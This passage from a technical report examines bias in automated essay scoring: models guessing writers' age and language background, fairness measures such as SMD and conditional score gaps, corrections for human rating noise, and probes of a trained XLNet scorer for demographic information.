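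Topic had a similar effect on advice. Neplenbroek and colleagues took real conversations and added a question at the end, such as what salary to ask for. The average recommendation differed by at most $883 between demographic groups, but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the conversation predicted the answer better than the person's demographics did. People who had been discussing a job search got lower figures, and younger people discuss job searches more often, so their average was slightly lower.

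Neither experiment involved scoring, and a rubric gives a model less room to apply its own preferences than a request to recommend posts does. But students who answer the same writing task still choose their own examples. If a scorer gives more credit for examples from the news than for examples from family life, and some groups use family examples more often, those groups will get lower scores even if the scorer has no information about who the students are.

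### Three answers about happiness

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested age guessing on writing closer to schoolwork. A boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45 had answered an extra-credit question on a college biology exam, "What is happiness? Are you happy?" Lee chose their answers because they run against stereotype. The boy's is the most formal and calls happiness a concept with "numerous interpretations", while the man's is mostly about season tickets for ice hockey.

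Six models matched the three answers to the three people. In a separate condition, they estimated each writer's age without seeing a list. Lee counted an estimate as right if it was within three years of the true age or gave a range that included it. The table shows results for the 17-year-old's answer and the confidence the models stated across all three answers in the matching task.

| Model | Matched correctly | Age estimated correctly | Average confidence when matching |
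|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 92% | 26% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 33% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 17% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 19% | 0% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 10% | 0% | 88% |

Random matching would be right a third of the time. Over all three answers, accuracy ranged from 94% for Claude Fable 5 to 23% for DeepSeek V4. Matching was easier than estimating partly because a model could find the boy by elimination, as with a closed list of authors, and because the labels gave gender as well as age. The two measures are not strictly comparable, since coming within three years of an age is a stricter test than choosing one of three labels.

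Lee ran more than 1,000 sessions, but all of them used the same three answers, so they show how consistently each model judges those answers, not how often models misjudge age in general. An answer from a different teenager might have reversed the ranking of the models. Lee did not test human readers for comparison and has since lost the signed originals, so nobody can check the recorded ages against them. The experiment does show that several models can repeatedly and confidently take formal writing as a sign that the writer is an adult.

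The wording of the instruction also changed the guesses. When Lee mentioned that the answers came from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy over the three answers dropped from 94% to 69%. Calling them answers to a written survey did not cause a similar drop. Adding a reminder that writers may adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%. Instructions for scoring essays normally describe the exam and the students, so a model scoring an essay may infer different things about the writer than it would from the text alone.

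### Why a wrong guess could matter

If a scorer's guess about the writer affects the score, it does so even when the guess is wrong. A scorer that mistakes a 17-year-old for an adult might lower the score by applying a higher standard, and one that mistakes a native speaker for a learner might lower it by checking more closely for errors.

Such errors are also hard to find by comparing groups. Suppose a scorer takes d points off every essay that it believes a learner of English wrote. Let r be the share of real learners whom it recognises and f the share of other students whom it mistakes for learners. The extra gap between the two groups' average scores is then

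gap = d × (r − f)

Suppose a scorer deducts half a point from every student it suspects of being a learner. If it suspects 60% of learners (r) and 20% of other students (f), the penalty lowers learners' average score by 0.2 points more than other students'. If it guesses no better than chance and suspects 30% of each group, the penalty creates no gap, but 30% of students still lose half a point. A model that is bad at recognising groups can therefore look fair on average while treating many students unfairly.

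Letting the model answer "uncertain" helps only if its confidence tracks its accuracy. In Lee's matching tests, stated confidence rose slightly with correctness for one model, Claude Fable 5. It had no detectable relation to correctness for two others, and the remaining three were more confident when they were wrong. A school could not make such a scorer safe by telling it to act only on confident guesses. To find a penalty like this one, a tester would have to record what the model infers about each writer, or change that inference and score the same essay again.

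## Measuring score gaps between groups whose essays human raters scored alike

Few schools can see what an automated scorer infers about a writer, but many have essays for which they know the human score, the machine score and the writer's group. Comparing these is the usual way to look for unfairness. The calculations are simple, but the results are easy to misread because most of the common measures can show a gap even when the scorer has no information about groups, and some can show almost no gap when it relies entirely on group membership.

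### The measures and the usual thresholds

The raw gap is the difference between two groups' average machine scores. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, calculated raw gaps for GPT-4o on about 5,200 ASAP 2.0 essays withheld from the public release. Asian and Pacific Islander students scored 0.71 standard deviations higher than Black students. The gap was 0.38 for economic disadvantage, 0.34 for English learner status and 0.08 for gender. But the human raters also scored Asian students higher than Black students, so nobody can tell from the raw gap whether GPT-4o added bias of its own. Burleigh and colleagues recognise this and suggest comparing essays of equal quality.

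The standardised mean difference (SMD) compares a group's machine scores with its human scores. In *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019) express each human score as a distance from the human average, in standard deviations, and do the same for the machine scores. A group's SMD is its average machine value minus its average human value. If a group is 0.20 above average by the human scores and 0.05 above by the machine scores, its SMD is −0.15. If the machine scores every essay lower than the human raters do by the same amount, every group's SMD is zero, because each set of scores is measured from its own average.

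The usual thresholds are rules of thumb from a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. An SMD beyond 0.10 in either direction calls for a closer look at how the scorer treats that group. Where scores have a standard deviation of one point, that threshold is a tenth of a point. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) lists the framework's limits for a scorer as a whole. The SMD should be below 0.15, and QWK should be at least the usual .70 and less than .10 below the QWK between two human raters.

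The conditional score gap compares only essays with the same human score. If human raters gave a set of essays a 4, and the machine's average for those essays is 4.1 for one group and 3.9 for another, the gap is 0.2 points. Groups are often too small for a separate comparison at every score, so researchers usually combine the scores in a regression. Loukina and colleagues define three regression measures, where S is the machine score and H the human score:

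| Measure | What the regression predicts | From what | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score accuracy | (S − H)² | group | errors are larger for some groups |
| Overall score difference | S − H | group | the scorer is more generous to some groups |
| Conditional score difference | S − H | H, then H and group | essays with the same human score get different machine scores |

The first two measures are R², the share of the variation in errors that group membership accounts for. The third is the increase in R² when a tester adds group membership to a regression that already includes H. None of the three shows which group benefits, so the tester also has to look at the regression's coefficients, which give each group's gap in points.

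A simpler measure is the difference in mean absolute error, which is the average size of the scorer's errors in one group minus the average size in the other. It leaves out the direction of the errors, so a scorer that adds half a point to every low-income student's essay gets the same result as one that deducts half a point.

### Why a scorer that ignores groups can still be flagged

Loukina and colleagues tested their measures on simulated scorers. They used 26,710 responses to an English speaking test, which human raters had scored from 1 to 4. The speakers were divided equally among six first languages. One simulated scorer added random noise to the human score and used no information about the speaker's first language. Its scores correlated .83 with the human scores. Even so, its SMD was −0.13 for German speakers and +0.11 for Japanese speakers, both beyond the threshold.

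This happened because a scorer trained to minimise its errors predicts scores closer to the overall average when its information is imperfect. Human raters gave German speakers an average of 3.35 and Japanese speakers 2.29, so the scorer lowered German speakers' scores and raised Japanese speakers' scores. When the researchers chose a subset in which every language had the same mix of human scores, the scorer's SMDs all fell below 0.02.

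Another invented scorer used only the speaker's native country and the country where they took the test. It gave each group roughly that group's average score, so its overall score difference was tiny, with an R² of .002. By that measure it looked fairer than a scorer that correlated .97 with the human scores, which had an R² of .012. But its conditional score difference was much larger, at .207. The conditional measure showed no significant effect for the scorers that ignored language.

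The conditional measure therefore worked well in the simulation, but Loukina and colleagues treated the human scores as free of error. When human scores contain errors, this measure can also flag a fair scorer.

### The gap that rating noise creates

An essay's true score, T, is the average score it would get from a very large number of trained raters. A single rater's score is H = T + e, where the rater's error, e, averages zero. The reliability of the human scores, ρ, is the share of their variance that comes from differences in T.

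Now take the essays in one group that all received the score H. If the group's average is μ, the best estimate of their average true score is

E(T | H) = ρH + (1 − ρ)μ

The estimate lies between H and the group's average because a score far above the average probably includes some luck. For two groups, A and B, with the same reliability, the difference between the estimates is

gap in true scores = (1 − ρ)(μA − μB)

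H cancels out, so the gap is the same at every score. The formula is exact if true scores and errors follow normal distributions with the same spread in both groups, and approximate otherwise.

Suppose human scores average 4.0 in group A and 3.2 in group B, with a reliability of .75. Among essays that human raters gave a 4, the average true score is 4.0 in group A and .75 × 4 + .25 × 3.2 = 3.8 in group B. A perfect scorer, which always gives the true score, would therefore score group A's essays 0.2 points higher on average, even though the human scores were identical. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, this gap is twice the usual threshold. Averaging two human ratings per essay raises reliability to .86 but still leaves a gap of 0.11 points.

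A fair scorer can seem biased in opposite directions, depending on the measure. Rating noise makes it appear to favour the higher-scoring group when we compare essays that human raters scored alike, but the pull towards the average makes it appear to favour the lower-scoring group when we compare all essays.

Loukina and colleagues found just such a reversal when they tested a real speech scorer. Compared with Spanish speakers, German speakers did 0.11 points worse on the overall measure and 0.16 points better on the conditional one. Two human raters correlated only .66 on these responses, so 1 − ρ is about .34. Multiplying that by each group's distance from the Spanish average gives the gap to expect from rating noise alone:

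| First language | Average human score | Gap expected from noise | Conditional gap found |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.35 | +0.15 | +0.16 |
| Spanish | 2.92 | – | – |
| Arabic | 2.74 | −0.06 | not significant |
| Korean | 2.63 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Chinese | 2.60 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Japanese | 2.29 | −0.21 | −0.33 |

The third column is a rough calculation from Loukina and colleagues' averages, and they don't report it themselves. It uses the reliability for all speakers together, which is higher than the reliability within one language, and this makes the expected gaps too small. It also assumes that the machine score rises a full point for each point of true score, which makes them too large. Even so, only the Japanese gap clearly exceeds what noise would produce. The other groups' gaps are not good evidence that the scorer treated them unfairly, though the match between their actual and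 expected gaps doesn't prove that it was fair.

### Correcting for the noise

The correction requires a second, independent human rating for at least some of the essays, because the correlation between the two ratings estimates ρ. Groups A and B again have human averages of 4.0 and 3.2, with a reliability of .75. In this example, the machine scorer's averages are 3.90 and 3.26, and within each group the machine score rises by 0.60 for each extra point of human score.

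The usual conditional gap is the difference between the machine averages, minus the part that the human scores explain:

(3.90 − 3.26) − 0.60 × (4.0 − 3.2) = 0.16

But noise in the human scores makes the slope of 0.60 too flat. Dividing it by the reliability gives the slope for true scores, 0.60/.75 = 0.80, and the corrected gap is

(3.90 − 3.26) − 0.80 × (4.0 − 3.2) = 0

Essays with equal true scores therefore get equal machine scores in both groups. The uncorrected conditional gap favours group A by 0.16 points. The overall difference favours group B by the same amount, because the scorer lowers A's average by 0.10 and raises B's by 0.06. *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring* (Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey, 2022) offers more formal tests for bias.

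The accuracy of a scorer also looks different once rating noise is removed. The proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE) measures how well the scorer predicts true scores:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error against T) / (variance of T)

Nobody can observe T, but the scorer's mean squared error against T equals its mean squared error against H minus the variance of the rating errors, which can be estimated from double-rated essays. Suppose human scores have a variance of 1.00 and a reliability of .75. The true scores then have a variance of .75, and the rating errors have a variance of .25. If the scorer's mean squared error against the human scores is .40, its error against the true scores is .15, and PRMSE is 1 − .15/.75 = .80. Casabianca and colleagues report that no PRMSE threshold is generally accepted. They describe one test question on which a scorer had an excellent QWK of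 .86 and an SMD of .01 but a PRMSE of only .25.

PRMSE could help a tester compare accuracy between groups. If raters disagree more about one group's essays, the scorer will seem less accurate for that group even if it predicts true scores equally well for both. PRMSE avoids this problem by subtracting each group's own rating noise. But it is a poor way to find a constant penalty, so the tester still needs the corrected gap. By Casabianca and colleagues' formula, moving all of a group's scores by δ standard deviations lowers PRMSE by only δ², so a penalty of 0.2 standard deviations would lower it by .04.

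None of these corrections removes a bias that the raters share, because the true score is an average of their scores. Whether a gap that remains after correction is unfair depends on what the test is supposed to measure.

### First-language offsets in TOEFL scores

Gayed tested for conditional gaps by having his trained version of Gemma 3 score all 12,100 essays in TOEFL11. None of these essays answered the two writing tasks the model had been trained on. The model gave half-point scores, which Gayed converted to the three bands in the public files. The model's band matched the human raters' band for 77.8% of essays, and QWK was .702, just above the usual minimum.

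Agreement was similar across languages, from 75.6% for Italian to 79.8% for Turkish, but the model's scores within each human band differed by language. Gayed standardised the model's half-point scores within each band and averaged them for each language. A positive offset in the table means the model scored a group's essays higher than other essays in the same band.

| First language | Share of essays in the high band | Offset (standard deviations) |
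|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | +0.55 |
| French | 41.8% | +0.32 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | +0.29 |
| Spanish | 41.6% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 35.8% | −0.01 |
| Italian | 28.5% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | −0.10 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | −0.23 |
| Arabic | 18.1% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | −0.34 |
| Korean | 23.0% | −0.34 |

On the model's own scale, speakers of the four European languages scored higher than speakers of the three East Asian ones in every band. The difference was largest for medium essays, at 0.33 points, compared with 0.30 for high ones and 0.21 for low ones. The languages ranked in a very similar order in all three bands, with rank correlations from .88 to .96.

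The offset can change a student's result. Of the essays that human raters placed in the high band, the model also placed 85.6% of those by German speakers there, but only 51.6% of those by Japanese speakers. In the low band, it agreed with the raters more often about East Asian writers (66.0%) than about European writers (48.3%), because it placed many of the European writers' essays in a higher band. These opposite errors largely cancel in the overall agreement rates, so those rates look similar across groups.

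Gayed found no sign that the offsets came from the training essays. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number of those essays, 56 and 52, yet their offsets have opposite signs. The groups may differ in skill within a band, or the model may respond to features of style, structure or error that come from the first language and do not affect a score under the rubric. Gayed could not separate these two explanations.

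The bands are wide enough for the first explanation to account for a gap of this size. The medium band covers human scores of 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5. Suppose that 20% of one group's medium essays scored 2.5, 30% scored 3.0 and 50% scored 3.5, for an average of 3.15. If another group's percentages were 50%, 30% and 20%, its average would be 2.85. A scorer that copied the human scores exactly would then show a gap of 0.30 within the band, close to the 0.33 that Gayed found.

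The offsets also closely follow the groups' overall skill. The correlation between the two columns in the table is .94, calculated here from Gayed's data rather than reported by him. Skill fits the offsets better than region does. Hindi speakers, who often reach the high band, have a large positive offset, although Hindi is not one of Gayed's European languages. Italian speakers, who reach it less often, have an offset of almost zero. Arabic speakers have about the same offset as Chinese speakers.

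Still, skill doesn't fully explain the offsets. French and Spanish speakers have nearly the same share of essays in each band, but their offsets differ by 0.21, with a standard error of only about 0.04 at 1,100 essays per language. German and Hindi speakers also have similar shares in the high band, and their offsets differ by 0.26. These pairs are the best evidence in Gayed's data that the model responds to something specific to the language, though French speakers might also be more skilled than Spanish speakers within each band.

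Gayed cites a 2025 study in which Liu, Qi and Lu trained GPT-3.5 on TOEFL11 essays. The model scored all four language groups tested higher than the human raters had, and the gap was largest for German speakers, at 0.29 standard deviations. A pull towards the average cannot explain that gap, because in an overall comparison like this one it would have lowered the German speakers' scores.

Separating the two explanations would require the original ETS scores or new ratings of a sample of the essays. Either would solve the problem of wide bands, but the analyst would still have to correct for rating noise.

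### GPT-4o, e-rater and Asian students

There is less evidence about general models that score from a rubric. In *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, Alghamdi and Alghizzi (2026) reviewed 52 studies of language models that score or give feedback on second-language learners' work, and judged the evidence on fairness underdeveloped. *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (Johnson and Zhang, 2024) reports one of the largest tests on American students. The two ETS researchers gave GPT-4o 13,121 PERSUADE essays and the human raters' scoring guide, but no example essays or information about the writers.

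The Hechinger Report published the main group results from a June 2024 draft. GPT-4o gave every group lower scores than the human raters did, averaging 2.8 overall against their 3.7. The gap was about 0.9 points for White, Black and Hispanic students. It was about 1.1 points for Asian American students, whose average fell from 4.3 to 3.2 but was still the highest. Johnson and Zhang adjusted the differences for random error in the human ratings. They described the extra penalty for Asian American students as not terribly large but too large to ignore, and did not know its cause.

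GPT-4o's penalty for Asian American students, who had the highest human scores, fits a limit near the top of the scale better than an even compression of all scores towards the middle. Human raters gave 732 essays a 6, and GPT-4o gave only three. Even compression would have lowered White students' scores more than Black students', because White students had a higher human average (about 3.9, compared with 3.3), but both groups lost about 0.9 points. Those averages are estimates based on the 0.9-point losses and a reader's comment under the article, which put GPT-4o's average at 77% of the human average for White students and 73% for Black students. Comparing Asian American students with others whose essays had the same true score would show whether the limit explains the whole penalty.

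The instructions may matter too. Burleigh and colleagues gave GPT-4o an example essay for each score and told it what percentage of essays received each score. Its averages were then close to the human averages for every group, and the difference for Asian and Pacific Islander students was not statistically significant. It still gave too many 3s and 4s, and no 6s. The two studies used different sets of essays, so this is only weak evidence that better instructions reduce the penalty.

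Older automated scorers have sometimes favoured Asian students. The Hechinger Report cites a 2012 study of e-rater, an ETS program that scores essays from hand-built features. On the TOEFL, e-rater tended to give students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher scores than human raters did. One possible reason is that some students had memorised well-organised paragraphs that human raters noticed were off topic. On a reading test, a scorer built in 2021 on BERT, an early language model, also gave Asian American students higher scores than human raters did.

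E-rater and Gemma 3 may differ less than their seemingly contradictory results suggest, because the two TOEFL studies made different comparisons. The e-rater study compared machine scores with human scores overall, while Gayed compared essays within a band and found that Gemma 3 scored those by Korean and Chinese speakers low. These speakers are below average in TOEFL11, so a fair but imperfect scorer would tend to favour them in the first comparison and penalise them in the second.

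### Nine scorers on the same essays

*Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2024) compared nine scorers on 20,626 PERSUADE essays from 12 writing tasks. Five were trained on other essays from the task they were scoring, and four only on essays from different tasks. The researchers tested each scorer for differences by gender, race, economic status, disability and English learner status. They found bias most often for economic status and relatively little for gender.

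The table gives the results for economic status. The three middle columns count the writing tasks, out of 12, on which a measure was statistically significant. The last column is the average error for better-off students minus the average error for disadvantaged ones, in points.

| Scorer | QWK | Overall accuracy | Overall difference | Conditional difference | Difference in mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
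| *Trained on the same task* | | | | | |
| BERT (3 Layers) | .811 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −0.005 |
| CNN-LSTM-ATT | .789 | 0 | 0 | 4 | +0.004 |
| R2BERT | .777 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −0.027 |
| SKIPFLOW-LSTM | .739 | 10 | 10 | 2 | −0.312 |
| SVM (Full) | .733 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.006 |
| *Trained on other tasks* | | | | | |
| SVM (Reduced) | .744 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.001 |
| PAES | .680 | 0 | 0 | 3 | +0.020 |
| Rank-SVM | .579 | 2 | 4 | 0 | +0.063 |
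| TDNN | .450 | 0 | 4 | 2 | −0.009 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that scorers trained on the same task are generally more biased, but most of the support comes from one scorer, SKIPFLOW-LSTM. Without it, the other four have significant results on fewer tasks, on average, than the second group for both overall measures (0 against 0.5 for accuracy, and 0.5 against 2.25 for difference). Only the conditional measure supports the conclusion, at 2.5 against 1.25.

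Even that difference may not reflect bias. The three most accurate scorers show significant differences only on the conditional measure, and the two least accurate show them mostly on the overall measures. A fair scorer would tend to produce this pattern if better-off students write better essays on average. Noise in the human ratings creates a gap in true scores between groups whose essays got the same human score. An accurate scorer reproduces that gap because it follows true scores closely, while an inaccurate one pulls scores more strongly towards the average. This explanation doesn't fully fit the results, since PAES is less accurate than the two SVM scorers but shows more significant differences on the conditional measure.

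Some of the significant results are probably also due to chance. Nine scorers, 12 tasks and three measures make 324 tests for economic status alone. At the 5% significance level, about 16 would be significant even if every scorer were fair. In fact 50 were, including 22 for SKIPFLOW-LSTM. The other eight scorers had 28 significant results in 288 tests, about twice as many as chance would produce.

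A negative difference in mean absolute error means only that the scorer made larger errors on disadvantaged students' essays. Yang and colleagues also read it as favouring better-off students, but the errors could have been in the disadvantaged students' favour.

### How large a group a tester needs

Splitting essays by writing task can leave very few in a group. Among the PERSUADE answers on summer projects mentioned earlier, 26 were by students labelled non-native and 849 by others. The standard error of a gap in average scoring errors is

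SE = s √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where s is the standard deviation of the errors, S − H, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. Take s as 0.6 points. That corresponds to an average error of about half a point, similar to the six most accurate scorers in the table. The standard error is then 0.6 × √(1/26 + 1/849), or 0.12 points.

A test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 0.33 points. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, that is more than three times the usual threshold. The test would detect a real gap of 0.10 points only about 13% of the time.

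The threshold also produces false alarms in a group this small. With 26 essays, a scorer that is fair to the group would still show a gap larger than 0.10 points about 40% of the time by chance. A tester who flags every group beyond the threshold will therefore investigate many harmless gaps, but would miss many real ones by waiting for statistical significance instead.

Adding essays from the larger group hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would leave the smallest detectable gap at about 0.33 points. To detect a gap of 0.10 points against 849 other students, the tester would need about 420 essays from the smaller group. Combining writing tasks is the easiest way to get them, provided the analysis allows for differences between tasks. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring*, a 2025 paper on small samples, describes a test meant to stay dependable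 with fewer essays.

If more essays aren't available, the tester can at least report the uncertainty. If the measured gap for the 26 students were zero, the 95% confidence interval would still run from −0.23 to +0.23 points, so the scorer could be taking a fifth of a point off each of their essays.

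## Testing whether a trained scorer holds group information

A tester with access to a scorer's internal features can check whether they contain information about the writer's group, which a score gap alone doesn't show. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the group from those features. When Kwako and Ormerod probed XLNet, the scorer they had trained on PERSUADE, they found mostly weak traces of the writers' groups and one very strong one. It is harder to find out whether the scores depend on those traces.

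### How a probe works

XLNet's last layer turns an essay's features, h₁ to hₙ, into a score by taking a weighted sum. A probe keeps everything below that layer. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Train the scorer on human-scored essays in the usual way.
2. Freeze it, so that a given essay always produces the same features.
3. Replace the scoring layer with a new layer that predicts a group label, such as "English learner".
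4. Train only the new layer, on essays by writers with known labels.
5. Predict the labels of essays that played no part in the training, and calculate the kappa between the predicted and true labels.

The new layer has its own weights, v, and a constant, c:

log-odds of the label = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ + c

If the lower layers weren't frozen, training could adjust them too, and the model could learn to detect English learners from scratch. The result would then show what information the essays contain rather than what the scorer retained. The probe takes a plain weighted sum, as the scoring layer does, so that any information it finds is in a form the scoring layer could use.

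Kappa is more useful than accuracy here because a probe for a small group can be highly accurate without ever predicting that a writer belongs to that group. Such a probe would have a kappa of 0.

### What XLNet's features contained

Kwako and Ormerod trained XLNet on 12,422 essays from 15 writing tasks, used 3,106 more to decide when to stop training, and tested it on 10,356. (They give the total as 25,488, but the three sets add up to 25,884.) They chose XLNet partly because it can process a long essay whole. Its scores had a QWK of .864 with the human scores and matched them exactly for 67% of essays.

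They then probed the frozen scoring features for group labels and trained separate XLNet classifiers to predict each characteristic directly from the text. The table gives the median kappa and the range over the 11 tasks that have results for every characteristic and more than a handful of test essays.

| Label | Classifier trained on the text | Probe on the scoring features |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | .26 (.17 to .31) | .22 (.06 to .28) |
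| White | .25 (.12 to .43) | .18 (.05 to .34) |
| Hispanic | .21 (.06 to .45) | .09 (.00 to .38) |
| Black | .11 (.07 to .16) | .13 (.04 to .21) |
| Asian | – | .07 (.00 to .16) |
| Economic disadvantage | .31 (.04 to .46) | .19 (.07 to .28) |
| English learner | .21 (.00 to .77) | .15 (.00 to .75) |
| Disability | .00 (.00 to .13) | .10 (.00 to .28) |

Most of these values are low. For two groups of equal size, a kappa of .22 means guessing the group correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Kwako and Ormerod use a scale that counts values up to .20 as no agreement and values from there up to .40 as minimal agreement.

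They treat the text classifiers as an upper bound on what XLNet could predict from the essays. That can't be right for disability, because the probe did better than the text classifier on 9 of the 11 tasks, and the scoring features come entirely from the text. A kappa of exactly zero often means that a classifier gave every essay the same answer, which is likely when only about a tenth of students have the label. A kappa of zero is therefore poor evidence that the essays contain no trace of the group.

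### English learners and distance learning

The probe's strong result was for English learners on the distance-learning task, where its kappa was .75. The text classifier's kappa was .77, so the scoring features had kept nearly all the information about learner status that the classifier could detect. If a quarter of the test essays were by learners and the probe labeled a quarter of the essays as theirs, a kappa of .75 would mean it classified about 91% of the essays correctly, identified 81% of the learners and mislabeled 6% of the other students.

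The unusually high share of learners explains part of this. In the data Yang and colleagues used, students labelled non-native wrote 25% of the distance-learning essays, compared with 3% to 7% of the essays on five other tasks. Kappa tends to be lower for a rare label, even when a probe separates the groups equally well. If only 4% of writers were learners, a probe that found 81% of them and mislabelled 6% of the others would have a kappa below .50.

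The probes did worse than that on the other five tasks, with kappas from .09 to .28, possibly because they had too few examples. If the training essays had the same proportions, learners wrote about 300 of those on distance learning but only about 20 of those on summer projects.

The source of the essays might also matter. Crossley and colleagues drew ELLIPSE, their collection of learners' writing, from state and national tests, and used labels that the states supplied. Its most common task is distance learning, with 489 essays, and its least common is summer projects, with 38. If learners' essays on distance learning came mostly from one state's test and the other essays from another's, a probe could separate them by traces of the test, such as its time limit, rather than by the students' English. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

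The learners on this task may also have been newer to English. They were in grades 9 to 12, and Crossley and colleagues suggest that the older learners in ELLIPSE may have moved to the United States at a later age. But students in the same grades did the Summer projects task, and the probe reached only .21 there, so age alone is unlikely to explain the result.

Of these explanations, only the high share of learners is supported by figures. A researcher could test it by reducing the number of learners' essays on distance learning to 20, retraining the probe, and measuring how far kappa falls. To test the source explanation, the researcher could apply the probe trained on all the distance-learning essays to essays on another task. If it still identified the learners, it would probably be responding to their English.

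### Whether a probe detects the group or the quality

XLNet's features are trained to predict scores, so they have to contain information about essay quality. Because groups differ in their average scores, a probe could identify English learners better than chance just by picking out weaker essays.

One check is to measure how well the score alone predicts the group. Based on the score distribution in *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025), PERSUADE scores have a standard deviation of about 1.16 points. Female students average 3.43 and male students 3.20. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, guessing gender from the score alone would give a kappa of about .08, well below the probe's median of .22. Economically disadvantaged students average 2.98 and other students 3.65, so guessing disadvantage from the score alone would give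 a kappa of about .2. The probe's median was .19, so on most tasks it may have detected only essay quality.

Essay quality can't explain the probe's .75 for English learners. That result would require learners' features to be about 2.4 standard deviations from other students' in the direction the probe uses, but learners' scores are only about 0.6 standard deviations lower. Both figures are rough calculations from the published averages, not results reported by Kwako and Ormerod.

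As a baseline, the number of words predicted gender with a kappa of only .058. Adding average word length, the number of sentences and a readability grade raised the kappa to .106. For race, disability and English learner status, the same four measures gave kappas below .06. So length explains little of how well the probes predicted gender or, in essays on distance learning, English learner status.

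Matching is a stricter control. The tester trains and tests the probe on essays with the same distribution of human scores in both groups, so the probe can't succeed by using score differences to tell the groups apart. Kwako and Ormerod matched essays this way when they compared scores, but not when they trained the probes. Even matching leaves some difference in quality, because human scores contain noise. If their reliability is about .85, matching removes only about 85% of the average quality difference between the groups.

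A tester should also check how high kappa could get by chance, by repeatedly shuffling the group labels among the essays and retraining the probe. Kappa from the true labels should be higher than nearly all the values from shuffled labels. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) used this method on 25 openly available language models, though it probed for the human score instead of a group. It had 21 to 30 answers for each of three writing tasks and used the best of each model's 16 to 42 layers. On the shortest task, 24 of the 25 models beat the shuffled scores at the 5% level, but only 9 did after a correction for the number of layers. Anyone who probes many layers for a demographic label and reports the best one needs the same correction.

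### Whether the score gaps show that XLNet uses the information

Even a probe that passes all these controls shows only that group information can be recovered. The scoring layer may give that information no weight, and a scorer may retain it only because nothing in training removed it.

If XLNet uses group information, equally good essays from different groups should get different scores. Kwako and Ormerod looked for such gaps using exact matching: they weighted the essays so that the two groups being compared had the same distribution of human scores, then compared XLNet's average scores. XLNet scored female students 0.06 standard deviations higher than male students, and Black students 0.07 lower than White students. Only these two gaps were statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

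Kwako and Ormerod conclude that XLNet slightly magnified differences already present in the human scores. But noise in the human scores produces the same pattern, through the gap of (1 − ρ)(μA − μB) derived earlier, where ρ is the reliability of those scores. The reported agreement of .745 between two raters estimates the reliability of one rating. For the average of two ratings, reliability rises to

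2 × .745 / (1 + .745) = .854

The table compares the gaps that noise alone would create with those found, all in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Human averages | Gap found | Expected, one rating | Expected, two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female – male | 3.43, 3.20 | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Black – White | 3.12, 3.42 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Hispanic – White | 3.08, 3.42 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
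| Asian – White | 3.37, 3.42 | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Economically disadvantaged – others | 2.98, 3.65 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.08 |
| English learners – others | 2.69, 3.35 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.08 |
| Students with a disability – others | 2.72, 3.33 | −0.07 | −0.13 | −0.08 |

The two columns of expected gaps are this report's own calculations from the published averages. They assume that raters are equally reliable for every group, that true scores vary equally within each group, and that XLNet's scores rise one point for every one-point rise in true scores. The averages cover the whole corpus, while the observed gaps come from the test essays.

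The two-rating column is more realistic because at least two raters scored each essay. XLNet's accuracy also suggests that the final scores are more reliable than a single rating. If their reliability were .745, a scorer that always gave the true score would correlate only √.745, or .863, with the human scores. QWK cannot exceed the correlation, but XLNet reached a QWK of .864.

Noise in two ratings would produce gaps within about 0.03 of the ones found, except between Asian and White students. This noise would account for roughly half of each of the two significant gaps, and for most or all of the gaps for economic disadvantage, English learners and disability. XLNet may still score some groups slightly unfairly, but these gaps are weak evidence that it does.

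The gap between Asian and White students was not statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction from what noise would produce. Essay length may be the reason. Asian students' essays averaged 504 words and White students' 427, so a scorer that gives longer essays slightly more credit than human raters do would favour Asian students. The same tendency could explain the rest of the gaps for female students, who wrote more than male students, and for Black students, who wrote less than White students. Kwako and Ormerod didn't test this explanation.

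Within the 11 tasks in the first table, the gap for English learners averages −0.21, about twice the overall estimate, and the paper doesn't explain why. Noise should have more effect within a task if scores vary less there, but the published figures don't show how much more.

XLNet did not appear to penalise English learners more on tasks where the probe found more information about them. The largest gaps were −0.37 on an essay about driverless cars and −0.33 on one about the "face" on Mars, and the probe's kappa for English learners was zero on both. On distance learning, where kappa was .75, the gap was −0.28. None of the gaps within tasks was statistically significant, so the comparison is only suggestive.

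### Matching on a different test

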